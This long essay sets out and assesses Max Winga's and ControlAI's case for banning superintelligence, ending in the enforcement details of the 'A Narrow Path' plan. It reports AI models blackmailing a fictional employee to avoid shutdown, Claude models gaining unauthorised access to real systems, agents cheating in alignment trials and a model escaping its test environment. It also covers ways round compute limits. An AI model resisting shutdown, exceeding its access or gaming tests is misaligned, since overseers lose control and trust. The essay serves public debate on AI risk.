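# Max Winga's case for prohibiting superintelligence

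## Who is Max Winga, and what does he want banned?

Max Winga is a physicist and former AI safety researcher who campaigns for a legal ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that is more capable than humans across a wide range of tasks. He argues that such a system would probably escape human control and could kill everyone, that nobody knows how to make one safe, and that governments should therefore stop anyone from building it. He works for ControlAI, a nonprofit that briefs lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. He speaks mostly to a general audience, through interviews and online video.

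Winga first encountered neural networks, the trained mathematical models behind most modern AI, while processing images of corn rootworm beetles in the American Midwest, according to CryptoSlate's interview *People deserve to know this threat is coming*. The interview dates from about August 2025, judging by the events it mentions. The interviewer writes that Winga, fresh out of college, dropped a plan to work on technical solutions and turned to safety research, public education and outreach. He was speaking in public about extinction by the summer of 2024. From that August, the show notes of *For Humanity*, The AI Risk Network's podcast about AI risk, linked to a speech of his under the title "A Stark Warning About AI Extinction". The podcast interviewed him on 13 January 2025 and introduced him as an "AI Safety Research Engineer". By July he was appearing as ControlAI's advocate, so he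 probably moved to full-time campaigning in the first half of that year.

Max Winga's employer, ControlAI, lists him as a policy analyst. According to its *About Us* page, ControlAI is a company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a type of nonprofit that may lobby without a cap. Andrea Miotti founded and runs it. Its staff draft legislation, brief politicians and produce campaign videos. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI wrote.

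### Where he argues it

Apart from his CryptoSlate interview, Winga's longest appearance in 2025 was in July, on episode 94 of The Peter McCormack Show, a British talk show. The show titled the episode *The 5-Year Countdown to AI Extinction*, but Winga himself told CryptoSlate a few weeks later that the world could reach "the point of no return" within two to five years, which would come before extinction.

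He also hosts a podcast, for which ControlAI (2025) lists three episodes. The guests on the first, ControlAI's *Avoiding Extinction with Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy*, were Miotti, who is Winga's boss, and Leahy, who heads the AI company Conjecture. The second guest was Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the third was an AI scientist and YouTuber who goes by Dr Waku.

He probably reaches the most people through work that doesn't carry his name. ControlAI's staff biography, *Max Winga*, credits him with advising on the scripts of over a dozen partner videos, which have drawn millions of views. ControlAI needs the partners because its own channel has almost no audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that everything on that channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid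 collaboration with an outside creator drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. Partners don't necessarily share ControlAI's views, though. SciShow's Hank Green told the paper that he takes the warnings seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill us.

### Superintelligence, alignment and loss of control

People in this debate use "superintelligence" in several senses, and the definition determines what a ban would cover. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) uses the word in its everyday sense of AI with an intellect beyond human capability. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* sets a higher bar, reserving the term for AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, and its *What is AI Extinction Risk?* adds that such AI would have that edge "at everything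 humans do".

Sanders and Casar's American bill of September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a much lower threshold. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A separate test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system could meet the first test while falling far short of outmatching a nation. Winga himself speaks more loosely of AI "smarter than us", which is too vague for a court to apply.

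Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, including in situations its training did not cover. A system can be both very capable and badly aligned, and Winga fears that combination.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, limit or shut down AI systems. Winga thinks this could happen quickly or slowly. In the fast case, a system escapes and people cannot get it back. He calls the slow case gradual disempowerment, the usual term. AI becomes better than people at one job after another, institutions give it increasingly powerful positions, and eventually the humans nominally in charge find that they no longer decide anything. This can happen without any AI rebelling, and there may be no single day on which anyone could have raised the alarm.

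### From extinction to a ban

Winga means extinction literally. He told CryptoSlate that he is not exaggerating for effect and that the word means every man, woman and child dead. He cites a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization", which he says the AI companies themselves believe. A catastrophe of that size could leave many survivors, so the range is not an extinction estimate, although the interviewer treats it as one. The interviewer also attributes the range specifically to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, while Winga attributes it to the companies in general. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species.

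The interviewer, not Winga, supplied some of the interview's most vivid lines, including the comparison with a drug that kills one patient in four and the one-in-three-million odds that the atomic bomb would destroy the earth. The interviewer also wrote that the chatbot that drafts people's emails has a one in four chance of killing them. This confuses a product already on sale with the systems Winga warns about, which companies are still trying to build.

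Winga says categorically of superintelligence that "anybody who builds it will lose control of it," because it would be smarter and more capable than the people trying to control it. He concludes that no human would win the contest between the United States and China. ControlAI itself says, more carefully, that no method exists to contain or control such a system. The difference affects how long a ban should last. If the problem is only that nobody has a method yet, a ban could end when somebody finds one, but it has to be permanent if whoever builds superintelligence must lose control of it.

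By November 2026, people at the top of the industry were voicing a similar worry. According to Giella, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than humans in every field. He also called it "lazy thinking" to say superintelligence is inevitable, and Winga had made a similar point the year before. But Wang wants the industry to leave its "default path" and build something that gives people more agency, while Winga wants nobody to build superintelligence.

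Winga told CryptoSlate that society can choose not to build "smarter than human AI systems." His precedents are nuclear arms, bioweapons and human cloning, which governments have restricted through treaties, regulation and continuing oversight. He thinks a crackdown would happen if the United States, China, Europe and the other key players agreed to it. In that interview he spoke of governments putting their foot down and of buying time, but never used the word "ban". Thephrase "prohibiting the development" of superintelligence is ControlAI's. He granted that restraint might not hold for a thousand years but still thought a delay worth having.

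In online comments, Miotti said ControlAI was unsure whether the work after a ban should include finding a safe way to develop superintelligence, but that a globally enforced ban would have to come first. He added that a ban is never finished, because it protects people only while someone maintains and updates the institutions that enforce it.

The two claims about danger do not justify a ban on their own. Winga's case also depends on governments being able to enforce one, and on the safety gained outweighing what people would lose by waiting. Someone could accept everything he says about extinction and still think a ban would fail, or would give the lead to whoever cheated.

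Winga would leave a great deal of AI alone. He told CryptoSlate that he wants breakthroughs in medicine and gains in productivity, and that the problem starts with systems that are smarter than us and that we can neither control nor align. Taken strictly, his statement covers only systems with all of these properties, and it leaves open what he would say about a superhuman system that someone could demonstrably control. Miotti wrote that even under a ban, powerful AI would still exist and society would still go through "radical disruption".

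### An uninformed public

Winga chose his work because he thinks so little has happened because most people do not know what AI companies are ultimately trying to build, what it threatens, or that there are options. He says the companies have "blindsided the world". The interviewer describes the problem as ignorance, not apathy. Winga thinks governments understand superintelligence well enough to want to race for it, but not well enough to see why racing is a bad idea. Miotti also describes a "massive awareness gap". If they are right, the problem is fairly easy to fix, because most people who learn of the danger will object to it.

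The best evidence that people are not indifferent came in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". It drew more than 110 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among millions who had just discovered that leading researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction.

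Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Fortune attributed the difference to reach and a changed political climate. Reach fits Winga's account well enough. The political climate fits less neatly, because it suggests that the public must be ready to hear a fact as well as able to find it, and campaigners have much less control over whether the public is ready.

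Opinion research raises a different difficulty for Winga. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Winga can explain this result, because people who have barely heard of the danger would rank it low. It is harder for him to explain why so few supporters take part, which activists themselves complain about. The AI Risk Network says that 80% of the public supports the cause but almost nobody turns up. If that figure is anywhere near right, many people already agree but stay at home, and telling them again may not move them.

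### The Brussels debate

That gap was the background to a live debate between Winga and John Sherman, the former journalist who hosts *For Humanity*. They debated whether campaigners should talk about extinction directly or start with the harms that people already feel. The debate took place in Brussels at PauseCon, a gathering of volunteers from the campaign group PauseAI, and Sherman released it on 15 March 2026 as The AI Risk Network's *We Debated the Future of AI Safety in Brussels* (2026). According to the network's description of the episode, Sherman thinks that nothing is working fast enough and that laws and treaties alone will not save anyone. The description does not indicate which side each man argued.

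Winga puts extinction first. In the CryptoSlate interview he hardly touched on job losses, and he did not raise deepfakes or children's safety. Sherman's podcast began with the same focus. Its show notes in 2024 described it as "solely about the threat of human extinction", but by the winter of 2025–26 he was giving long interviews to people with another approach. The journalist Jacob Ward argued that focusing on extinction alone alienates the public. PauseAI's new chief executive, Maxime Fournes, presented job losses and harm to young people as ways to introduce the larger subject. Two weeks after the Brussels episode, Sherman's guest was Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation, who had data showing that searches about AI and jobs, children or suicide outnumbered searches about AI and extinction. Trippenbach suggested that "This isn't fair" may move more people than a warning that everyone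 will die.

Miotti favours the direct approach partly because a coalition built on every grievance against technology might go on to ban technologies that ControlAI does not want banned. He would consider that a bad outcome, though better than extinction. He also thinks the movement needs common knowledge, meaning that people know about the extinction risk and know that others know about it too. Talking about data centres or chatbots does not produce this common knowledge.

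Some practical experience also supports this side. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research nonprofit Palisade Research, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that strangers in bars and airports ignore the technical vocabulary but want to hear more when he says "I think we might all die". A video by the YouTuber Drew Spartz flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views. Spartz's experience shows how strongly the format rewards the more lurid word, but what people click on is weak evidence of what they will support.

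It seems that campaigning on present harms would attract more people, but campaigning on extinction would be more likely to get superintelligence banned. People who join over lost jobs or a local data centre may be satisfied with severance rules or planning refusals, which would leave superintelligence legal. The risk of Winga's approach is that a campaign demanding the ban itself stays too small to win it. Coxon's post, six months after Brussels, showed that the extinction message can reach an enormous audience without a softer message first. But the post came from an insider giving up his job, which a campaign group can't arrange.

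## Why does he think superintelligence cannot be made safe?

Winga never sets his argument out in order, but the pieces are all in his CryptoSlate interview:

1. AI companies are trying to build systems that are smarter than people.
2. Nobody can reliably give such a system human goals.
3. A system that is more capable than people and has other goals would win any conflict with them.
4. So whoever builds one loses control of it.

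Hardly anyone disputes that the companies are trying to build superintelligence. *The Problem* (2024), a fuller version of the argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, adds a reason to think they won't stall at the human level, which is that computers have tended to pass it quickly. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human. Go is a favourable example because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, but MIRI also points to hardware, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire.

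The claim that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humans depends on how superintelligence is defined. Connor Leahy, who advises ControlAI, told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that if a more intelligent species wanted our resources, he would expect it to win. That is true almost by definition if superintelligence means AI more powerful than any nation, as ControlAI defines it. It is much less obvious for a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill.

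His argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about goals. If people could reliably give a superintelligence human goals, it would have no reason to fight anyone. The argument also depends on the assumption that a superintelligence would have goals of its own and pursue them hard. Winga doesn't defend this in the interview. He says only that it "does what it wants with the world". MIRI treats this assumption as a separate step that needs its own argument, and optimists attack it.

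Even solving the goal problem might not make superintelligence safe. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than the system going rogue. An obedient superintelligence would still be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. This argument also supports a ban, but it differs from Winga's, which is that no one would control a superintelligence.

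### Two ways to lose control

Sudden loss of control requires every step of Winga's argument to hold: a system has its own goals, comes into conflict with people and wins. Gradual disempowerment could happen without conflict, and arguably without superintelligence. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don’t work 100%*, one contributor imagines humans dwindling over a generation without noticing that they have lost control, while the AIs that grow their food and guide their armies turn out to be less loyal than they seemed.

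A ban on superintelligence alone may not prevent gradual disempowerment, a large part of which is the automation of labour. In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about ControlAI's policy plan, Miotti said that at current rates AI would automate the vast majority of labour even during a 20-year ban.

Winga's forecast of a "point of no return" within two to five years dates from about August 2025, so it covers roughly mid-2027 to mid-2030 and nobody can check it yet. It may also be hard to check later, because if people can lose control gradually without noticing, they can pass the point of no return without noticing. Miotti gave a wider range for superintelligence itself, three to 15 years from 2024. He didn't think the exact date mattered much, because even five to ten years is a tight deadline for governments.

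Winga's short timetable is more plausible if AI starts to speed up AI research. The description of his episode of The Peter McCormack Show lists a runaway "intelligence explosion" among its topics. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI systems, the improved systems make the next improvements faster, and progress becomes too fast for people to supervise. ControlAI's plan would bar AIs from improving AIs for this reason.

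Some people at the companies expect the process to begin soon. Lermen (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put a 60% chance on AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen also reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted a fully automated research system by the same year, but cautions that these are public statements from commercial labs. But when Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers from industry and academia, 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, though they disagreed about how soon it would come.

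### What training leaves unknown

The worry about goals starts with how companies make these systems. Engineers write the code that trains a large language model, but they don't write the model's behaviour. The code repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers in a network until the network predicts text well. Leahy said on the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2023 that people grow neural networks rather than write them. Nobody can tell from the finished numbers what the model will do in every situation.

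Companies then turn this text predictor into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first is trained further to give answers that would score well. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti, not Winga, compares this to raising an animal you don't understand by giving it candy when it does something nice and hitting it with a stick when it doesn't. The trainer sees the behaviour improve without learning what is going on inside the animal or what it will do somewhere else. Similarly, a model that had learned to value honesty would look the same as one that gave honest answers because they earned a reward, until honesty was no longer rewarded. Miotti adds that the companies themselves don't expect RLHF to scale to superintelligence.

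He also complains that there is no science of measuring intelligence. Scaling laws, the observed patterns linking computing power to performance, let developers predict that a bigger model will be better, but not which abilities it will have. A company could therefore build a dangerous system before knowing it was dangerous.

Looking inside the models would help, and interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal activity means. Two of the leading teams have moved away from seeking a complete account. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Lindsey's reason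 is that safety teams need the help now, and he does not say that full understanding is impossible. Still, reading a model's goals directly from its internals is probably a long way off.

### How likely do insiders think disaster is?

The 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe that Winga attributes to "these companies" appears to be Dario Amodei's own estimate. Amodei gave that range in a 2023 podcast interview with Logan Bartlett, and it covered the risks of people misusing AI and of AI provoking conflict between them, as well as loss of control.

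In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger joined in, and that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher.

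Nobody knows how to calculate these odds, and estimates vary widely. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton giving 10% over 20 years as a reasonable number for governments, and on another occasion saying he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports a range from the researcher David Dalrymple that starts at 5%, and points out that even this could make AI the biggest threat humanity faces. These estimates are high enough to justify drastic action, but they also leave a good chance that things go well, which is hard to reconcile with Winga's statement that anybody who builds superintelligence will lose control of it.

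### The blackmail experiment

The CryptoSlate article, rather than Winga himself, cites an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, in which researchers had AI models handle email at a fictional company. In one version, the researchers told the model to serve American interests. The model then read that the company planned to shut it down and change direction, and that Kyle, the employee responsible for the shutdown, was having an affair. According to the article, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

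The article attributes this to "strong self-preservation instincts". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes reasoning from such runs that suggests something less like an instinct. The model went ahead with blackmail, described in its reasoning as "an ethical gray area", because decommissioning would permanently end its ability to serve American interests. Survival was a means to its goal, which supports Winga's case more than an instinct would, because almost any goal would give a system the same reason to resist a shutdown.

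The scenario was deliberately contrived. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, quoted in Willison (2026), said the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The 96% rate was measured in a situation built to tempt the model, so it is not the probability of such behaviour in an ordinary office. The experiment can show that safety training had left the behaviour possible in models from several companies, and that the models would choose it under pressure, but not how often such pressure arises.

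Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This explanation makes the result less sinister, but a model playing a villain could still do damage if it had access to real email.

### What the evidence of 2026 adds

Anthropic has since trained the blackmail out of its models, and how it did so is some of the best evidence against Winga's pessimism. Kutasov and colleagues traced the blackmail to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and gave the model no practice in using tools such as email. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations. The average rate of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell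 only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

A much smaller set of conversations worked just as well, although the AI in them faced no dilemma and only advised a user who did. Training in one setting therefore changed behaviour in a very different one, which Miotti says nobody can count on. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, according to an Anthropic summary that skybrian quotes in *Teaching Claude why*.

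However, Kutasov and colleagues found a case in which good scores were misleading. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, its blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on the test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They also call the alignment of superintelligent models "still an unsolved problem".

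Claude models have also misbehaved outside fictional scenarios. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing its hacking skills. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In three other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In all four cases, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards because the testers wanted to see what they could do.

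Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Critics can dismiss the blackmail experiment as fiction, but not these incidents. The incidents also fit Winga's argument, because the models pursued their task in ways nobody had authorised. But since the safeguards were off, they are poor evidence of how often the public versions would do the same.

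In December 2026, seven months after Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also expects problems to become harder to catch by reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

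### Could AI do the alignment research?

Researchers who expect alignment to keep up with capability have a serious reply, which is that more capable AI can also do more alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sets a milestone of AI that does this research at least as well as the top human experts. After that, the field could do everything human researchers would have done, but much faster. Winga treats capability purely as a threat, while Carlsmith also sees it as the most promising source of a solution.

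There is already some evidence that this can work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search the literature, propose training methods and test them on small models. The agents reduced all ten failures they worked on, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse. On deception, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the humans.

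Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, so the agents could tell whether a fix had worked. Aligning a superintelligence involves questions that nobody can score this way, such as whether a system smarter than its examiners is hiding something. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that on such questions automated research could persuade people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. The agents share training data and methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a hundred studies that agree may be little stronger as evidence than one. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three trials at Arcadia Impact in which agents told to raise a score would sometimes "brazenly cheat". Each trial's logs contained a couple of hundred dense code submissions, and researchers who read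 them often misunderstood what had happened. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that using the powerful machine to align itself is "very scary" and that he would rather not build it.

Other optimists doubt that superintelligence would have hostile goals at all. One commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* replied to Hubinger that today's models already show that intelligence "doesn't always look like ruthless optimization". The commenter argued that training starts from a benign base and that it would take a great deal of selection to push a model away from it. This challenges an assumption that Winga does not defend. The incidents during hacking tests are some evidence against the commenter's view, since Anthropic itself saw in them a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, but the success of Kutasov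 and colleagues' training supports it.

The evidence strongly supports Winga if he means that nobody has solved alignment for superintelligence, and Anthropic's own researchers say the same. But the evidence doesn't show that nobody can solve it. Winga says every builder must lose control because the system would be smarter than its makers. That explains why they couldn't overpower a hostile superintelligence, but not why they couldn't build a friendly one. MIRI makes a narrower claim, predicting extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods".

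## How would the ban in "A Narrow Path" work?

*A Narrow Path*, a policy plan that Andrea Miotti, Dave Kasten and Tolga Bilge posted online on 7 October 2024, sets out ControlAI's version of a ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), lists a fourth author, James Newport. Winga is not an author of the plan and seems to have joined ControlAI some months after it came out, but his public case matches it closely and cites the same historical precedents. The plan adds numerical limits, licences and inspectors.

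The plan has three phases. In Phase 0 (Safety), countries pass laws to stop anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. In Phase 1 (Stability), they set up international institutions to keep rivalry between countries from undoing those laws. In Phase 2 (Flourishing), scientists learn enough about intelligence to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

### What Phase 0 forbids

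The authors want four conditions to hold during Phase 0: no AIs improve other AIs, none can break out of their environment, none are "unbounded", and none become superhuman at general tasks. Six policies are meant to secure this:

1. a ban on developing superintelligence;
2. a ban on AIs that can break out of their environment;
3. a ban on AIs that improve other AIs at machine speed;
4. a rule that developers may deploy only systems with a valid safety justification;
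5. a licensing regime, with limits on general intelligence;
6. an international treaty that commits countries to the same red lines.

Miotti thinks the other rules depend on the one against AIs improving AIs, because a system that can improve itself can outgrow any limit. To spare ordinary software, "A Narrow Path" applies this rule only when one "found system" improves another. Found systems are its term for AI that developers arrive at through mathematical optimisation instead of writing it by hand. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute podcast that a clear violation would be GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. Developers could still use AI to transcribe their meetings, and Nvidia could still use it to design chips. He would leave the cases in between to the courts.

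When "A Narrow Path" appeared on a forum, one commenter called this rule either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. An author replied that the definition of found systems made the rule much less burdensome, since it left most software alone. Another commenter asked whether the definition covered nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, and Miotti confirmed on the podcast that it does. Anyone could still use ChatGPT to write an email, but an AI company could not use it to build the next ChatGPT. Miotti acknowledged in 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers' work. Read literally, the rule would also forbid the automated alignment research that optimists are counting on.

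The ban on breaking out has a similar purpose, since a limit is useless if the system can leave the place where it applies. Miotti's example is OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a broken hacking exercise in 2024. It gained access to the machine running the exercise, started a new environment and solved the challenge there. It never left the server, and Miotti accepts that people disagree about whether this counts as breaking out, so he wants outside inspectors to decide. If developers found that a model could break out, they would have to remove or constrain that ability, or give up the model. The Claude models that got into real computer systems in 2026 would probably have broken this rule.

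An unbounded AI is one whose developer cannot say in advance what it will be able to do. Engineers work out how much traffic a bridge can carry before they build it, and Miotti wants AI developers to work out what their systems will be able to do in the same way. A network trained only to spot cancer in scans would easily meet that requirement, as would AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. A general model might meet it if its developer could show, for instance, that it had learned no chemistry.

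Miotti thinks a general system could in principle be bounded but says nobody has done it, which makes this rule potentially far more restrictive than the ban on superintelligence. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has said current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Today's general chatbots would fail if regulators insisted on strong evidence, but the rule would change little if regulators accepted whatever evidence companies can now produce.

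### The limits on computing power

Since nobody can measure intelligence well enough to write a limit into law, the plan mostly uses computing power as a proxy. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a separate brief for lawmakers, describes three licences. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and data centres and cloud providers would need another to operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Developers building on a licensed model would need the third, which the regulator would grant automatically if they didn't make the model significantly more capable. A company that broke the prohibitions could lose its licences, have its systems deleted and face prosecution.

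The plan's April 2025 edition also bans training above 10²⁷ FLOP and computing sites above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes the same training limit but allows larger sites. MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), would cap training at a thousandth of ControlAI's limit.

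| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Sites banned above | Sites licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no fixed cap | 16 H100 chips |

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) had recommended a lower limit, with a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti's limit therefore rose a thousandfold in less than two years, even though better algorithms were letting developers do more with the same amount of computation. The higher figure is probably a concession to what companies had already built.

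Compute is attractive to regulators because it is physical, whereas a new algorithm can spread as a file. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors, and three firms produce the fast memory those processors need.

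### Could someone build it in a basement?

Winga argues that nobody will build superintelligence in a basement, and for now the arithmetic supports him. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. A site at the plan's cap would hold about 10,000 of them and, at full speed, would take just over three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Miotti compares this delay to a nuclear "breakout time", the time a cheater would need to finish a weapon. A hundred H100s, which fit in a 12-metre container, would take about 300 years.

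A data centre hidden in a warehouse is a more serious problem than one in a basement. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well outsiders could find AI data centres of various sizes. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building that size. One satellite-image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four below that. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. At 100, nothing outside reveals the site, and it uses a similar amount of electricity to each of millions of ordinary businesses.

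So the plan's hard cap is close to the smallest size that satellites can reliably spot. Its licence threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s, is far below that size, so inspectors would have to find the smaller sites through sales records, chip registries and informants. However, the classifier's sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better than researchers using public data.

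Koopmanschap and Barten also cannot rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if somebody tries hard to hide it, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 could pass 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. Of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A ban would therefore work best if governments started tracking chips before many more disappeared.

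Someone could also try to evade the ban by splitting the training between many small sites. Miotti replies that the slow connections between sites make this inefficient, and that inspections and sanctions could deal with it. Koopmanschap and Barten are more worried, because training methods that need less communication are making this kind of evasion easier.

### What 20 years of better algorithms would do

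A fixed cap gets weaker every year because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would fall below the licence threshold in less than seven years. After ten years, the container of 100 H100s could train it in about four months instead of 300 years. After 20 years, the system would need only about 10²¹ FLOP, a millionth of today's amount.

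The actual rate may be faster. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated from a decade of language models that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At eight months, it would halve 30 times in 20 years, a billionfold drop, and a single H100 could do the job in under an hour. The trend would probably break long before then, especially if a ban also slowed research. But even at 14 months, the drop would be more than a hundred-thousandfold, so a fixed cap would fail well before the 20 years were up.

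One commenter called this the plan's primary weakness, because watching large data centres does not stop people from inventing better algorithms. Miotti largely agrees about the problem. He calls compute the best available proxy for intelligence, but still only a proxy, and he accepts that models which do more computing while answering challenge limits on training. He doesn't think they defeat the whole plan, because it has other rules besides the cap.

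The most obvious remedy is to keep lowering the limit. Scholefield and colleagues describe an earlier treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil under which governments would meet at least once a year to review the limit. Other researchers suggest a review every couple of months. Miotti also wants to test AIs on the same tasks as human remote workers. A system that did better than the workers would count as having crossed a compute threshold, however little computing it had used. The bans on breaking out and on AIs improving AIs apply to models of any size.

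These rules would work reasonably well on a company that has a licence and lets inspectors in. They would do much less against a secret project, because inspectors can't test a model they don't know exists. Lowering the limit helps only if someone can still find the sites that exceed it, which would get harder as those sites got smaller.

MIRI's draft treaty goes further here. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that only MIRI's would require owners to bring their chips together in monitored facilities. The treaty also includes tamper-proof cameras, surprise inspections, limits on chip production, protection for whistleblowers and checks on where AI researchers work. Inspectors could rerun a declared training job to see whether the result matched, and they would keep chips switched off if they couldn't verify what the chips were doing. The treaty would also prohibit research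 that advances towards superintelligence, which would address the source of the algorithm problem. Scher and colleagues think their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that further advances in AI would weaken it.

### Inspectors and a shared laboratory

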